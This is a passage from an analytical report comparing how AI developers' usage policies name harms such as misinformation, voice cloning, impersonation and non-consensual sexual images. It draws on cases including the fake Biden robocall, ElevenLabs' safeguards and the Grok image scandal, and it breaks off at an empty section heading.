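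Developers may name some harms for the benefit of outsiders. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to regulators and firms that build on the models. A regulator can quickly check whether a policy names a harm, but not whether the developer thinks "harmful" covers it. Klyman found that more policies explicitly prohibited misinformation (26 of 30) than child sexual abuse material and other harm to children (21), and suggested that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to the severity of harm.

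A less cynical explanation for at least part of that difference is that child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, so a ban on unlawful content already covers it. Much misinformation is lawful, so a developer that wants to prohibit it has to name it or rely on a vaguer clause. This can't be the whole explanation, because over 40 of the 127 restrictions Klyman counted concern content that may be illegal anyway.

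Adding names to a list also makes its omissions look more deliberate. This risk is greatest in lists like the one in OpenAI's "Protect people" section, which has no word such as "including" to show that its items are examples.

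## When other developers added the same prohibitions

Most of the wording compared so far comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, but dozens of companies publish similar lists. If several of them begin naming the same harm, they may have learned of it from the same scandal, responded to the same law, or copied one another. The best starting point for comparing them is Klyman's study of 30 developers' policies as they stood in April 2024.

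### What 30 developers prohibited in 2024

Klyman looked for each developer's rules first in its terms of service, then in the licence of its main model, and then in any separate document that the terms or licence made binding. He went through every policy line by line to build his list of 127 prohibited uses, then went through the policies again to mark which uses each one named. He marked a use only if the policy's wording was nearly identical to the category's.

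Because of this strict rule, the counts measure how policies are worded better than what they cover. Only seven policies named weapons. A developer that forbids helping anyone to injure people has largely forbidden weapons design too, but it would not be counted as prohibiting weapons unless its policy named them.

Twenty-six policies prohibited harassment, and the same number prohibited misinformation. Privacy violations and discrimination were each prohibited in 21 policies, medical advice in eight, surveillance in seven, and content that promotes eating disorders in four. Nine developers listed political content such as campaigning among their prohibited uses, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not.

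The number of prohibited uses also varied greatly. Anthropic named 69, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, Meta 44, Mistral 38, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi only six. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, averaged 24.5 prohibitions, compared with 20 for developers that keep their models on their own servers. Klyman suggests that prohibitions are less of a burden for open developers because they often can't enforce them. That is plausible, but the standard deviations are about 14 and 15, so with 12 open and 18 closed developers the difference could easily be due to chance.

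Klyman measured the similarity of two policies as the share of the 127 categories on which they agreed, including categories that neither policy named. This method makes short policies look alike. The Technology Innovation Institute named six uses and Together, another open developer, named seven. Even if they had no prohibition in common, they would disagree on only 13 categories and agree on the other 114, or 90%.

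Anthropic's policy agreed with those of Amazon, Meta, Mistral and three other developers on less than 60% of categories, so it differed from each of them on at least 51. Amazon's cloud service distributed models from all of these developers. To enforce their policies, it would have had to use several quite different lists or apply the strictest rule in each category to every model. Klyman found little evidence that cloud providers had built the filters needed for this.

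He also worried that broad prohibitions block useful work. For example, using a chatbot to answer clients might spare sex workers some harassment, but they can't do this if the developer bans all sexual content. His example of illegal drugs is less convincing. He argues that restrictions on drug content affect organisations that try to make drug use less dangerous, but the Character.AI rule he quotes concerns buying and selling drugs, so it would not stop a charity from writing a leaflet about clean needles.

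### Later surveys

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then respond. Five indicators concern usage policies: who may use the model, which uses the company allows or prohibits, how it enforces the policy, how often it enforces it, and whether the rules differ between regions.

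The average score on these five indicators was 69%. Anthropic met all five and Meta only two. Every company met the indicators on users and uses, so those must be the two Meta met. It did not disclose enough about enforcement or regional differences to meet any others. OpenAI had earlier described its use of reviewers, automated detection, warnings and bans, but it disclosed much less about enforcement for its o3 model in 2025.

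The index measures disclosure, so a company with three prohibitions could earn the same points as one with sixty. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the content of five companies' terms, collected in November 2025, and sorts the rules into 15 categories. Anthropic had rules in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in 8 and xAI in 7.

Davidson and colleagues drew their categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, which helps explain why those two companies come out ahead. The table also seems to undercount Google's prohibitions. Google has no mark for privacy or for compromising computer systems, but its policy at the time prohibited tracking people without their consent, spreading malware and disrupting other people's infrastructure.

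Neither survey follows the same prohibitions through successive versions of a policy. Researchers have tracked changes in related documents. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), for example, used archived pages and changelogs to find 205 changes in 48 AI vendors' policies on reporting security flaws. The same method would suit usage policies, and Google's shows what it can reveal.

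### Google's revision of December 2024

On 17 December 2024, Google replaced its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2023), which dated from 14 March 2023. PPC Land's *Google updates prohibited use policy for generative AI with clearer guidelines* (2024) calls this the policy's first comprehensive revision. Google's announcement, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, said the company was not introducing new policies or changing how it enforced them. It gave non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as an example of what the policy now covered explicitly.

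Google said it was making its prohibition of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) explicit, which is a fair description. The 2023 policy did not name such images, but its prohibitions of sexually explicit content and harassment already covered most faked nudes. Google also said it was making its prohibitions of phishing and malware explicit, but the 2023 policy had already named both.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also relaxes some rules. The 2023 version prohibited automated decisions in areas such as finance and employment, listing them under content intended to mislead. The new version prohibits them only where they seriously harm someone's rights and no human supervises them. A bank may therefore use Gemini, Google's main model, to recommend which loans to refuse if an employee checks the results.

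Google dropped its prohibition on content with "unfair or adverse impacts on people". The 2023 text probably barred a gym from using Gemini to write adverts meant to put off older customers. Whether the new text bars this depends mostly on whether local law forbids such adverts.

Google also changed its exemptions for art and education. In 2023 its ban on sexually explicit content did not apply to artistic, scientific, educational or documentary work. Since December 2024 Google "may make exceptions" to any of its prohibitions for such purposes. A painter who wants help with a nude study therefore no longer has a clear exemption, but Google may now allow other prohibited content, such as extremist propaganda for a history lesson.

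### When each developer first named the newer harms

The table shows when seven developers named four newer harms. "By" means that the developer named the use no later than that date. A blank cell means only that the table gives no date, and the company may still prohibit the use.

| Developer | Imitating a voice or likeness | NCII | Chatbots that harm minors | Actions by agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
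| Google | March 2023, as impersonation | December 2024 | | |
| Meta | | | | |
| Microsoft | | | | |
| Mistral | | | | |
| DeepSeek | By November 2025, as impersonation or deception | | | |
| AI21 Labs | | | | By April 2024, for automatic posting |
| Cohere | | | | By April 2024, for automatic posting |

Google's rule on impersonation covers a cloned voice only if the user means to deceive and does not disclose the imitation. A website that openly offers songs in a dead singer's cloned voice doesn't break it. A Google help page titled *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* goes further and includes "using someone's image without their consent" among the violations the company looks for. The policy itself doesn't say that Google objects to using a photograph without consent when there is no deception.

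Klyman reports that in April 2024 Meta and Mistral restricted sexual content only where it concerned prostitution or sexual violence. This suggests that neither company had named non-consensual intimate imagery in its prohibitions by then, although a ban on sexual violence might cover some of it.

Among these early rules, those on automatic posting come closest to covering agents. AI21 Labs prohibited posting its models' output without human intervention anywhere that more than 100 people might see it. The rule covers what a system does with its text, but not an agent that deletes files or spends money.

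No developer has an entry for chatbots that harm minors. Google's 2023 policy named "sexual chatbots" as an example of explicit content, whatever the user's age, and the 2024 version dropped the example. All five companies that Davidson and colleagues compared had rules to protect children, and OpenAI's covered grooming and dangerous challenges. But a rule against using a chatbot to groom a child doesn't clearly cover a chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to depend on it.

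The blanks are partly a result of how companies publish their terms. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a study of six platforms for romantic chatbots, found that only Grok's offered earlier versions of its terms of service. The date on a current document shows only when the latest text took effect. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) dates Microsoft's current Services Agreement to 30 September 2026, but any rule in it could be years older. Independent archives such as Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online terms, can fill some of these gaps. Wheeler (2025), for example, recorded both the publication date and the effective date of a change to Claude's privacy policy in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*.

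### Shared events, laws and copying

Even a complete table would need careful reading, because developers revise their policies often enough that some revisions will follow a scandal by coincidence. Suppose ten developers each revise their policy once a year, at random times, and a scandal breaks. On average, 2.5 of them will publish a revision in the next three months anyway, and the chance that at least two will do so is about 76%. Two revisions soon after a scandal are therefore weak evidence that it caused either of them. Eight of the ten adding the same new prohibition would be much harder to explain by chance.

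Chance would then be unlikely, but the dates still wouldn't show whether the companies were reacting to the same event, following a law, or copying. The wording can help, since shared legal definitions suggest a statute, while a shared unusual phrase that appears in no law suggests a common drafter or source. If companies describe the same harm in quite different words, a shared event becomes more likely, though lawyers can also copy an idea and reword it.

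The clearest evidence of copying comes from licences. BigScience and BigCode, two international research groups, released models under Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), a family of licences with a largely standard set of use restrictions. Their policies and the policy of Databricks, a data company, agreed on more than 90% of Klyman's categories. All three also prohibited automatic posting online, which only two other developers in the study did. This rare clause is better evidence of copying than the overall score, because categories that none of the policies mention can inflate the score.

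Developers who copy a whole policy may not have considered each item. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, use Meta's Llama 2 licence. Many of their makers may have just kept the licence that came with the model they adapted, so it would be a mistake to count them as 3,000 decisions to prohibit weapons.

Law is a good explanation for the rules on state interests in Baidu's and DeepSeek's policies, because those rules use much of the language of Chinese guidance from February 2024. But Klyman recorded the policies two months after the guidance, so his study can't show whether the companies added the language in response or already had it. The EU AI Act's disclosure duty can explain why a company publishes a list of prohibited uses but not why the list includes NCII, because the duty doesn't require any particular prohibition.

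Shared events are harder to establish. Google mentioned neither a scandal nor a statute when it announced its 2024 revision. Wan and colleagues had similar difficulty explaining why OpenAI and Anthropic received the same score on 85 of the 100 transparency indicators. Both companies belong to an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but the researchers knew of no evidence that it coordinated its members' disclosures. Companies with similar customers, critics and regulators may act alike without agreeing to.

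Companies that added the same prohibition at the same time did not necessarily have the same gap in their policies. Google's general ban on explicit content already covered most nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) before Google prohibited it by name. If a developer had previously prohibited only prostitution and sexual violence, the same addition would have filled a real gap.

### Amending the terms of a downloaded model

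When OpenAI changes its usage policy, the new rules apply to the next request a customer sends to its servers. Developers of open-weight models can't rely on this. They often attach their restrictions to a particular release, as BigScience did with BLOOM and Meta with Llama 2, and people who have downloaded the model can keep using their copy.

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model in March under a licence that prohibits fraud and malware. In September the developer releases a better model whose licence also prohibits romantic chatbots for teenagers. The company runs the March model on its own computers and uses it to offer such a chatbot. The company has accepted only the March licence, so the new prohibition probably doesn't bind it unless the March licence lets the developer change the rules later.

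The same problem arises when a developer relaxes a rule. Meta's Llama 2 licence prohibits using the model's output to improve other AI models. In July 2024 Meta allowed this for the output of Llama 3.1. A laboratory that uses both models may therefore train a new model on Llama 3.1's output but not on Llama 2's, and it has to keep track of which model produced each text.

Developers can try to write licences that they can update later. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers a set of medical models and anything derived from them, and Google reserves the right to update it. This gives Google a better argument that a later prohibition applies to an existing copy. A user could still reply that they never saw or agreed to the update, and Google might not know that they had the model.

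Even the original restrictions may be hard to enforce. These licences depend on copyright, and Klyman notes that it's unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. He also cites an argument that a developer can't sue people who received the model from someone else. He still expects most companies to comply, because their lawyers want to avoid the risk.

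Some models have no restrictions to amend. Mistral released Mixtral-8x7B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't limit how people use the model. The terms for Mistral's own online service, however, contained the 38 prohibitions that Klyman counted, so the rules depended on whether customers ran the model on Mistral's servers or their own. Mistral didn't publish the weights of a later flagship, Mistral Medium 3, which makes it much easier to apply new rules to everyone who uses that model.

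New releases give developers of open models some influence, because customers who want a better model have to accept its current licence. This influence is weakest over harms that older models can already cause. Someone who makes faked nudes with a model from 2023 has little reason to upgrade and can keep using that model even if the developer later amends the licence.

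## Voice cloning and impersonation

The best-known misuse of a cloned voice involved a tool that ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech, ran on its own servers. So unlike the publisher of a downloadable model, ElevenLabs could block a voice or close an account as soon as it learned of a problem. Its terms already prohibited impersonation before the incident, so its later amendments are a good test of what a developer gains by naming a harm more precisely.

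### Why "impersonation" fits cloned voices badly

Developers train a voice-cloning system on many people's speech, so it can already turn text into speech in a wide range of voices before a user uploads a recording. The recording only has to supply what distinguishes the speaker, such as pitch, timbre and accent, and a short sample contains much of that. PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used* describes an early ElevenLabs tool that needed one minute of speech and could then read out up to 2,500 characters of any text in that voice.

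Early rules on impersonation mostly concerned false claims. OpenAI (2023) prohibited users from representing output as "human-generated when it is not". Anthropic's June 2024 policy uses "impersonate" both for presenting a machine's work as a human's and for falsely attributing content to a real entity. In writing, an impostor usually has to claim to be someone else, for example by signing that person's name, but a cloned voice identifies the person without that claim. Cloning a voice can also wrong the speaker when nobody is deceived, as when a studio openly replaces an actor with a clone.

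Soon after ElevenLabs opened a test version of its voice-cloning tool to the public in January 2023, Vice reported that members of 4chan, an anonymous message board, appeared to have used it to make fake recordings of celebrities saying racist things. In one fake, the actress Emma Watson read from *Mein Kampf*, and in another, Joe Biden announced that American troops would go to Ukraine. ElevenLabs acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases", according to Fortune (2023), and said it was exploring safeguards.

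By October 2023 ElevenLabs required consent for some voice clones. Its chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, told Forbes (2023) that users needed the speaker's "explicit consent" if the result could be "damaging or libelous", so harmless clones apparently needed none. The company had also introduced a "voice captcha", which made users record a random word so that the system could compare their voice with the one they wanted to clone.

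### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to save their vote for the November election. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, reconstructed what happened from emails, payment records and an interview with Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible.

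According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer approached a calling company on Friday and emailed his script to an acquaintance at 8:57 on Saturday morning. The acquaintance, a magician whom Tuquero (2024) names as Paul Carpenter, used ElevenLabs' software and sent back two versions of the recording at 10:13. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150. On Sunday, Kramer told the calling company to display the phone number of a former state party chair, who was working on a campaign to get voters to write Biden's name on the ballot. The company had made 9,581 calls by 7:12 that evening.

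Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination. The Phillips campaign denied involvement, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI.

The tool that produced the voice was hard to identify. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that Bloomberg ran the recording through ElevenLabs' own detector, which gave a 2% likelihood that it was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. Pindrop, a voice-fraud detection company, then removed the noise and silence and compared the audio with samples from more than 100 speech systems. Pindrop concluded that the voice almost certainly came from ElevenLabs, whose detector gave the cleaned recording an 84% match.

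ElevenLabs suspended the user's account after learning of Pindrop's findings, according to Bloomberg's unnamed source. The company therefore acted under its existing rules before it wrote new ones, but only after outsiders alerted it to the violation. At the time, five of ElevenLabs' 40 staff worked on content moderation.

The financial penalties had little to do with the imitation. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for sending misleading caller ID information with intent to defraud and cause harm, an offence that doesn't depend on what the caller says. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The FCC had initially sought $2 million, WBUR (2024) reported.

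New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for the imitation on 11 counts of impersonating a candidate and 11 of voter suppression. A jury acquitted him of all 22 in June 2025. The defence argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary, according to the Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). The defence also called the primary a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it. Kramer said he would not pay the FCC's fine.

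The verdict doesn't show which of these arguments persuaded the jury. But a rule against "impersonating a candidate" leaves room for the argument about the missing name, and the defence would have had a much weaker case against a rule that explicitly covered the use of a person's voice.

### What the rules of January 2024 already covered

Eighteen days after the calls, the FCC released the ruling *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). According to JD Supra, it confirmed that existing restrictions on calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also apply to AI voices. The FCC's press release went further, announcing that the agency had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. The existing restrictions generally depend on the consent of the person who receives the call, not the person whose voice the caller imitates.

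The Biden message was a recording, so the word "prerecorded" already covered it. The ruling matters more for systems that generate speech during a live call. The FCC had suggested the ruling's interpretation in November 2023, two months before the robocall, though the scandal may have hurried the ruling.

ElevenLabs was in a similar position. When it announced new election safeguards, it noted that its terms already prohibited using its platform "to impersonate or harm others". GZERO Media describes the old impersonation ban more narrowly, as protecting private figures, and dates the change to February 2024. But in January the company's website allowed clones of public figures for parody if listeners could tell it was a joke, an exception that would have been unnecessary if users could clone public figures for any purpose. The robocall was not parody, and in a voice-cloning company's terms,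 "impersonate" almost certainly means imitating a voice. ElevenLabs' prior coverage is therefore best graded as "named".

OpenAI had adopted its four short rules eleven days before the calls. Its policy prohibited the robocall at least under its general ban on using output to harm others, which covered a message that tricks people out of voting. Its November 2023 contract with businesses also prohibited using its services in a way that violates "any third party's rights" (OpenAI, 2023). The clause does not list those rights, but it could help someone whose local law gives them a right to control the use of their voice.

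Anthropic's 2023 policy prohibited political campaigning by businesses. Claude did not produce speech at the time, but the ban would probably have applied if Kramer, who owned a consulting firm, had asked Claude to write his script. "Covered by general wording" therefore seems the right grade for this case.

None of the three companies therefore had a clear gap in its rules, and ElevenLabs had already enforced its own. ElevenLabs's later amendments fit Kaplow's explanation, in which a developer names a harm that has become frequent, better than Hart's account of unforeseen cases, because people had been using its tool to fake Biden's speech for a year.

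### ElevenLabs' list of forbidden voices

In February 2024, ElevenLabs added a "no-go voices" filter that aimed to stop users from cloning the voices of candidates in presidential and prime ministerial elections, starting with the US and the UK. The filter protects only the people on its list. OPB's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024) reports that in one test that May, the tool blocked the voices of the American and British politicians but generated those of others.

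ElevenLabs has kept extending its list of people whose voices users may not clone. Shortly before the US election in November 2024, the company reported in *An update on our preparation for elections* that the list covered hundreds of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities. By 2026 the list was meant to cover "widely recognized figures" in general, and the company revises it as new election cycles begin.

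Less famous people have to rely on the voice captcha. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* describes a version in which users read a newly generated script aloud and the system compares their voice with the uploaded sample. This is stricter than requiring consent, because a man whose grandmother has agreed to let him clone her voice can't pass the check unless she reads the script herself. The check may not apply to all of ElevenLabs' cloning tools, since the company's safety page mentions technological verification only for the professional one.

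ElevenLabs also revised its written policy in 2024, prohibiting users from mimicking "political candidates and elected government officials". This wording would have defeated one of Kramer's arguments, since Biden was an elected official whether or not he was on the ballot. The revision came months before the trial, so it cannot have been a response to the verdict.

ElevenLabs also prohibited political campaigning, including "promoting or advocating for a particular candidate, issue, or position" and soliciting votes or financial contributions. Anthropic's June 2024 policy has almost the same wording. ElevenLabs probably adapted it from Anthropic, or both companies used a common source. Either way, ElevenLabs' rule was too broad, as Anthropic's was. A resident who used a synthetic voice to read out her case for a cycle lane would have broken it, even though she would not have been imitating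 anyone.

ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) describes its categories and examples as "not exhaustive." The company reserves the right to restrict, or require approval for, risky uses that the policy doesn't expressly address. In 2024, it admitted that it could not foresee every use of its tools.

### How OpenAI came to name voice and likeness

OpenAI's current policy forbids using someone's likeness, including their voice or photorealistic image, without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The 2026 changelog entry doesn't mention this clause because the clause predates that revision. An archived copy from OpenAI already contains the clause, and the policy was online by 3 October 2025.

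In July 2025, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) had already prohibited editing images or videos of real people without their "explicit consent", as well as creating them to impersonate or harass. This guidance did not cover voices, as the later clause does, but it was stricter in one respect. Someone who adds a cartoon hat to a colleague's photograph without asking violates the guidance but probably not the clause, because nobody would think the hat was real.

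Complaints about Sora 2, the video generator that OpenAI released at the end of September 2025, probably led to stricter safeguards in the app and not to the clause in OpenAI's policy. Users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. On 20 October, Cranston, OpenAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies issued a joint statement on protecting voices and likenesses, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). OpenAI had published the clause more than two weeks before that statement, and it could hardly have drafted a policy for all its products in the few days after Sora 2's release.

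OpenAI seems to have added the clause because it anticipated what its own product could do. A developer preparing to release a new capability has good reason to reread its list of prohibited uses. The usual explanations for an amendment don't fit this one very well, because the old wording already covered much deceptive imitation, no public scandal over Sora 2 had yet forced a change, and the clause has no obvious statutory source.

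OpenAI also kept "impersonation" as a separate item, next to fraud and scams. Unlike that item, the likeness clause falls under privacy and treats a voice as belonging to a person, so the victims include the person whose voice is copied as well as the listener. Another difference is that a user can break the likeness clause without intending to deceive anyone, because it depends on what a recording could make people believe.

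### Anthropic's rules on disclosure

In 2026, Anthropic added items to its rules on democratic processes. One prohibits sending voters or officials mass automated calls or messages that "conceal their artificial origin". Another prohibits content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, official, campaign or news outlet, and its examples include "synthetic media not disclosed as synthetic".

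The item on automated calls applies regardless of consent or imitation. A charity could break it with a truthful reminder to vote, read by an invented volunteer, if the call hides that the voice is synthetic. The 2024 policy probably covered this, because it prohibited using results to convince people that they were communicating with a human. But the charity could have argued that nobody communicates with a recording, an argument that the 2026 wording rules out.

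The 2024 policy applied more clearly to undisclosed fakes of candidates. It prohibited both "deceptive or misleading digital content", including media, and discouraging participation in an election. By 2026, OpenAI had made consent central to its rule on likeness, while Anthropic no longer mentioned consent in its rule on impersonation and had moved towards judging impersonation by whether it misleads the audience.

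Many state legislators also proposed disclosure rules. In the first six weeks of 2024, lawmakers in 27 states introduced bills on election deepfakes, and many of the bills would require disclaimers on AI-generated media (Michigan Public, 2024). These proposals may have influenced Anthropic, but its wording is too general to show whether they did.

### Parody, the dead and one's own voice

The table compares how OpenAI's likeness clause and Anthropic's 2026 rules would treat four uses of a cloned voice.

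| Use | OpenAI's likeness clause | Anthropic's 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| The fake Biden robocall | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A labelled comic sketch in a senator's voice | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| An unlabelled documentary in which a dead president reads his letters | Prohibited if read literally | Probably prohibited |
| A mayor's own cloned voice phones 20,000 voters without disclosure | Allowed, though OpenAI bans campaigning separately | Prohibited |

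OpenAI's clause has no exception for parody. An obvious joke doesn't confuse anyone about authenticity, but the clause covers imitations that "could" confuse people. If a comedian labels her sketch as satire and a stranger reposts the audio without the label, the sketch could mislead people, as almost any good imitation could. Anthropic's exception for clearly disclosed parody lets it judge the comedian by what she published, which seems fairer because she has no control over the repost.

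American legislators have less freedom than developers to restrict impersonation, because the First Amendment generally prevents governments from banning lies outright. A private company can ban even honest satire. ElevenLabs may have done so in 2024, since its summary of the ban on mimicking candidates and officials mentions no exception for satire.

Consent is a poor test for imitations of dead people, who cannot give it. Read literally, OpenAI's clause prohibits every confusing imitation of a dead person, even one the family has approved. But "someone" arguably means a living person, and OpenAI's practice was closer to that reading. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's website, notes that OpenAI still allowed videos of dead celebrities after strengthening its rules.

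Sora marks every video with visible and invisible signs of its origin, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. OpenAI could argue that these marks keep such videos from confusing anyone, but they don't address the families' main complaint. Robin Williams' daughter Zelda called the videos of her father "disgusting" and "not what he'd want", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. When OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr., it called them "disrespectful depictions", applying a standard that the likeness clause doesn't contain. A rule on dead people would need to address dignity and specify who may consent on their behalf.

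When people clone their own voices, consent is easy to establish but doesn't protect listeners. The mayor in the table has agreed to the use of her voice, so OpenAI's likeness clause doesn't prohibit the calls, even if 20,000 people believe she phoned them herself. Anthropic's item on automated calls covers this case because it applies regardless of whose voice is used.

A ban on particular voices can also harm the people it is meant to protect. ElevenLabs has helped lawmakers who lost their voices speak again with synthetic ones. In the 2024 post describing this work, the company also announced its ban on mimicking elected officials and said that its filter blocks many officials' voices. It must therefore make exceptions or not count speaking in one's own voice as mimicry, but it doesn't explain in the post how a senator who loses her voice would get past the filter.

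## Sexual images made without consent

A faked nude can humiliate the person shown even if it is labeled as fake, whereas a cloned voice usually causes harm when listeners believe it. Rules against deception therefore miss much of the harm from faked nudes. Developers have mostly relied instead on rules that ban sexual images altogether or ban them when the person shown has not agreed.

### Early rules for image generators

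Suppose a novelist asks an image generator for a picture of two invented adults having sex. A man uploads a colleague's holiday photograph and asks it to remove her clothes. The second picture is less explicit because it shows no sex act, but it wrongs a real person. A ban on sexual content treats both requests as the same problem, while a ban on harming people applies only to the second.

OpenAI released the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. Rakova's *Computer Says No* quotes its early policy, which banned images that are "not G-rated or that could cause harm". G is the American rating for films suitable for children. The policy listed "adult" and "harassment" separately among its eleven categories of violation, so it already distinguished sexual content from harm to a person. But the list was broad enough to confuse users. Rakova reports that the system refused a request for its "feelings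 for environmental degradation", and she couldn't tell which category she had violated.

OpenAI also had safeguards for real people, but they were meant to prevent a different harm. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the company rejected uploads containing realistic faces, and attempts to depict public figures, to reduce the risk of "deceptive content". It would have rejected the colleague's photograph whatever the man wanted to do with it, but only for as long as it blocked faces. By July 2025 OpenAI let users edit pictures of real people who had consented, so it needed a rule about what the edits could show.

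Some later safeguards protected public figures but not private individuals. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes a blocklist of specific public figures and a filter that removes generated images of public figures.

Developers of open models mentioned consent early, but not always the consent of the person shown. Hugging Face hosts a model card, a page describing a model and its limits, for a relative of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The card lists "Sexual content without consent of the people who might see it" as an example of misuse. Someone who made a sexual picture of a person without their consent would comply with that item if he sent the picture only to friends who wanted it. He would still violate the card's wider prohibition on content that is "cruel to individuals".

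### Stability AI's ban on explicit content

In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, gives a technical reason to limit sexual content in a model's training data. Some models can combine things they learned separately. A model trained on adult pornography and on ordinary photographs of children may therefore be able to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual images or other sexually exploitative material involving anyone under 18, even if its training data contains none. Removing either the pornography or the photographs of children from the training data makes this much harder.

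The Decoder quotes a blunter version of the safety argument from an early dispute over Stability AI's limits: "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW" (sexual content). Critics accused the company of censorship, and a project called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, replied that people could still fine-tune Stable Diffusion (train it further) on sexual images. That may have reassured artists, but it weakens the safety argument, because anyone who does this restores the sexual content that the company removed.

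These limits applied to the model, but from 31 July 2025 Stability AI also prohibited users from making explicit content. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) gives as examples NCII, illegal pornography, and content "relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence". The policy also covers people who run the models on their own computers, where it is as hard to enforce as any other open-weight licence.

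Stability AI's ban on explicit content appears to have been a real change. *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), from Civitai, a site for sharing and running image models, calls it a new restriction that had caused "frustration and debate". Civitai withdrew Stability AI's core models from its image generator the day before the policy took effect.

This was a new prohibition for the novelist. It probably mattered less for the colleague, since existing rules on cruelty or privacy tend to cover images that undress a woman without her consent. The wording is also broader than necessary. A diagram for a contraception leaflet is content "relating to" sexual intercourse, though Stability AI could answer that the heading limits the section to explicit material.

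The same policy's list of "violations of AI laws" closely follows the prohibited practices in the EU's AI Act. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is not on that list, and the Act did not ban such images at the time, so the Act can't have been the source of the policy's NCII item.

### The Grok images of December 2025 and January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into xAI's social network X. Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* dates a new version of Grok's image and video tool to July 2025. It included a "spicy" mode that removed protections against adult content. From December, journalists and regulators reported that people were using Grok to make sexually suggestive images of young women and girls and share them on X.

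Users could ask the Grok account to alter a real person's photograph with a prompt as simple as "put her in a bikini". Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing in response to users' prompts. Musk meanwhile promoted the feature by posting a picture of himself in a bikini. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* (Belanger, 2026) cites estimates that perhaps millions of people were harmed in the days after his post.

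xAI had prohibited much of this a year earlier. In the policy that took effect on 2 January 2025, xAI (2025) told users not to engage in "Depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" or in the sexualization of children. Bloomberg Law confirms that the rule on children was in force when the scandal broke. The rule on pornographic likenesses is also in the version of August 2026, so it presumably applied in between.

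But these rules covered some kinds of image more clearly than others. A sex scene with a real woman's face was clearly "named", as was a sexualized picture of a girl in minimal clothing, because the rule on children applied to sexualization, not just pornography. A faked nude of an adult was probably named too, although a user could argue that nudity alone isn't pornographic. A faked picture of a woman in a bikini is harder to grade, because few people would call it pornography. xAI's closest other wording prohibited violating a person's privacy or "right to publicity", which is roughly a right to control the commercial use of one's identity. The highest grade that fits is therefore "covered by general wording", and even that depends on local law.

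xAI's list was least clear about the prompt that became a symbol of the scandal. The word "pornographic" has what Hart called a core of settled meaning, and users found a way to humiliate people with images that fell just outside it.

xAI's old policy listed pornographic likenesses as a prohibited use without adding a condition about local law. But it introduced them as an example of "illegal activities", which gave users in countries without a law against such images a weak argument that the rule didn't apply to them. Musk's picture of himself also made bikini edits look like an approved use, although he had chosen to post it and the women in other people's edits had made no such choice.

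Better wording alone would probably have changed little. Bloomberg Law described the images of minors as an apparent violation of Grok's "own acceptable use policy", but the policy binds only users and does not oblige xAI to build a system that refuses such requests. Musk blamed the problems partly on "user requests", according to The Verge (2026). This fits how the policy assigns responsibility, but Grok's own account published many of the resulting images.

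### Restrictions and regulators

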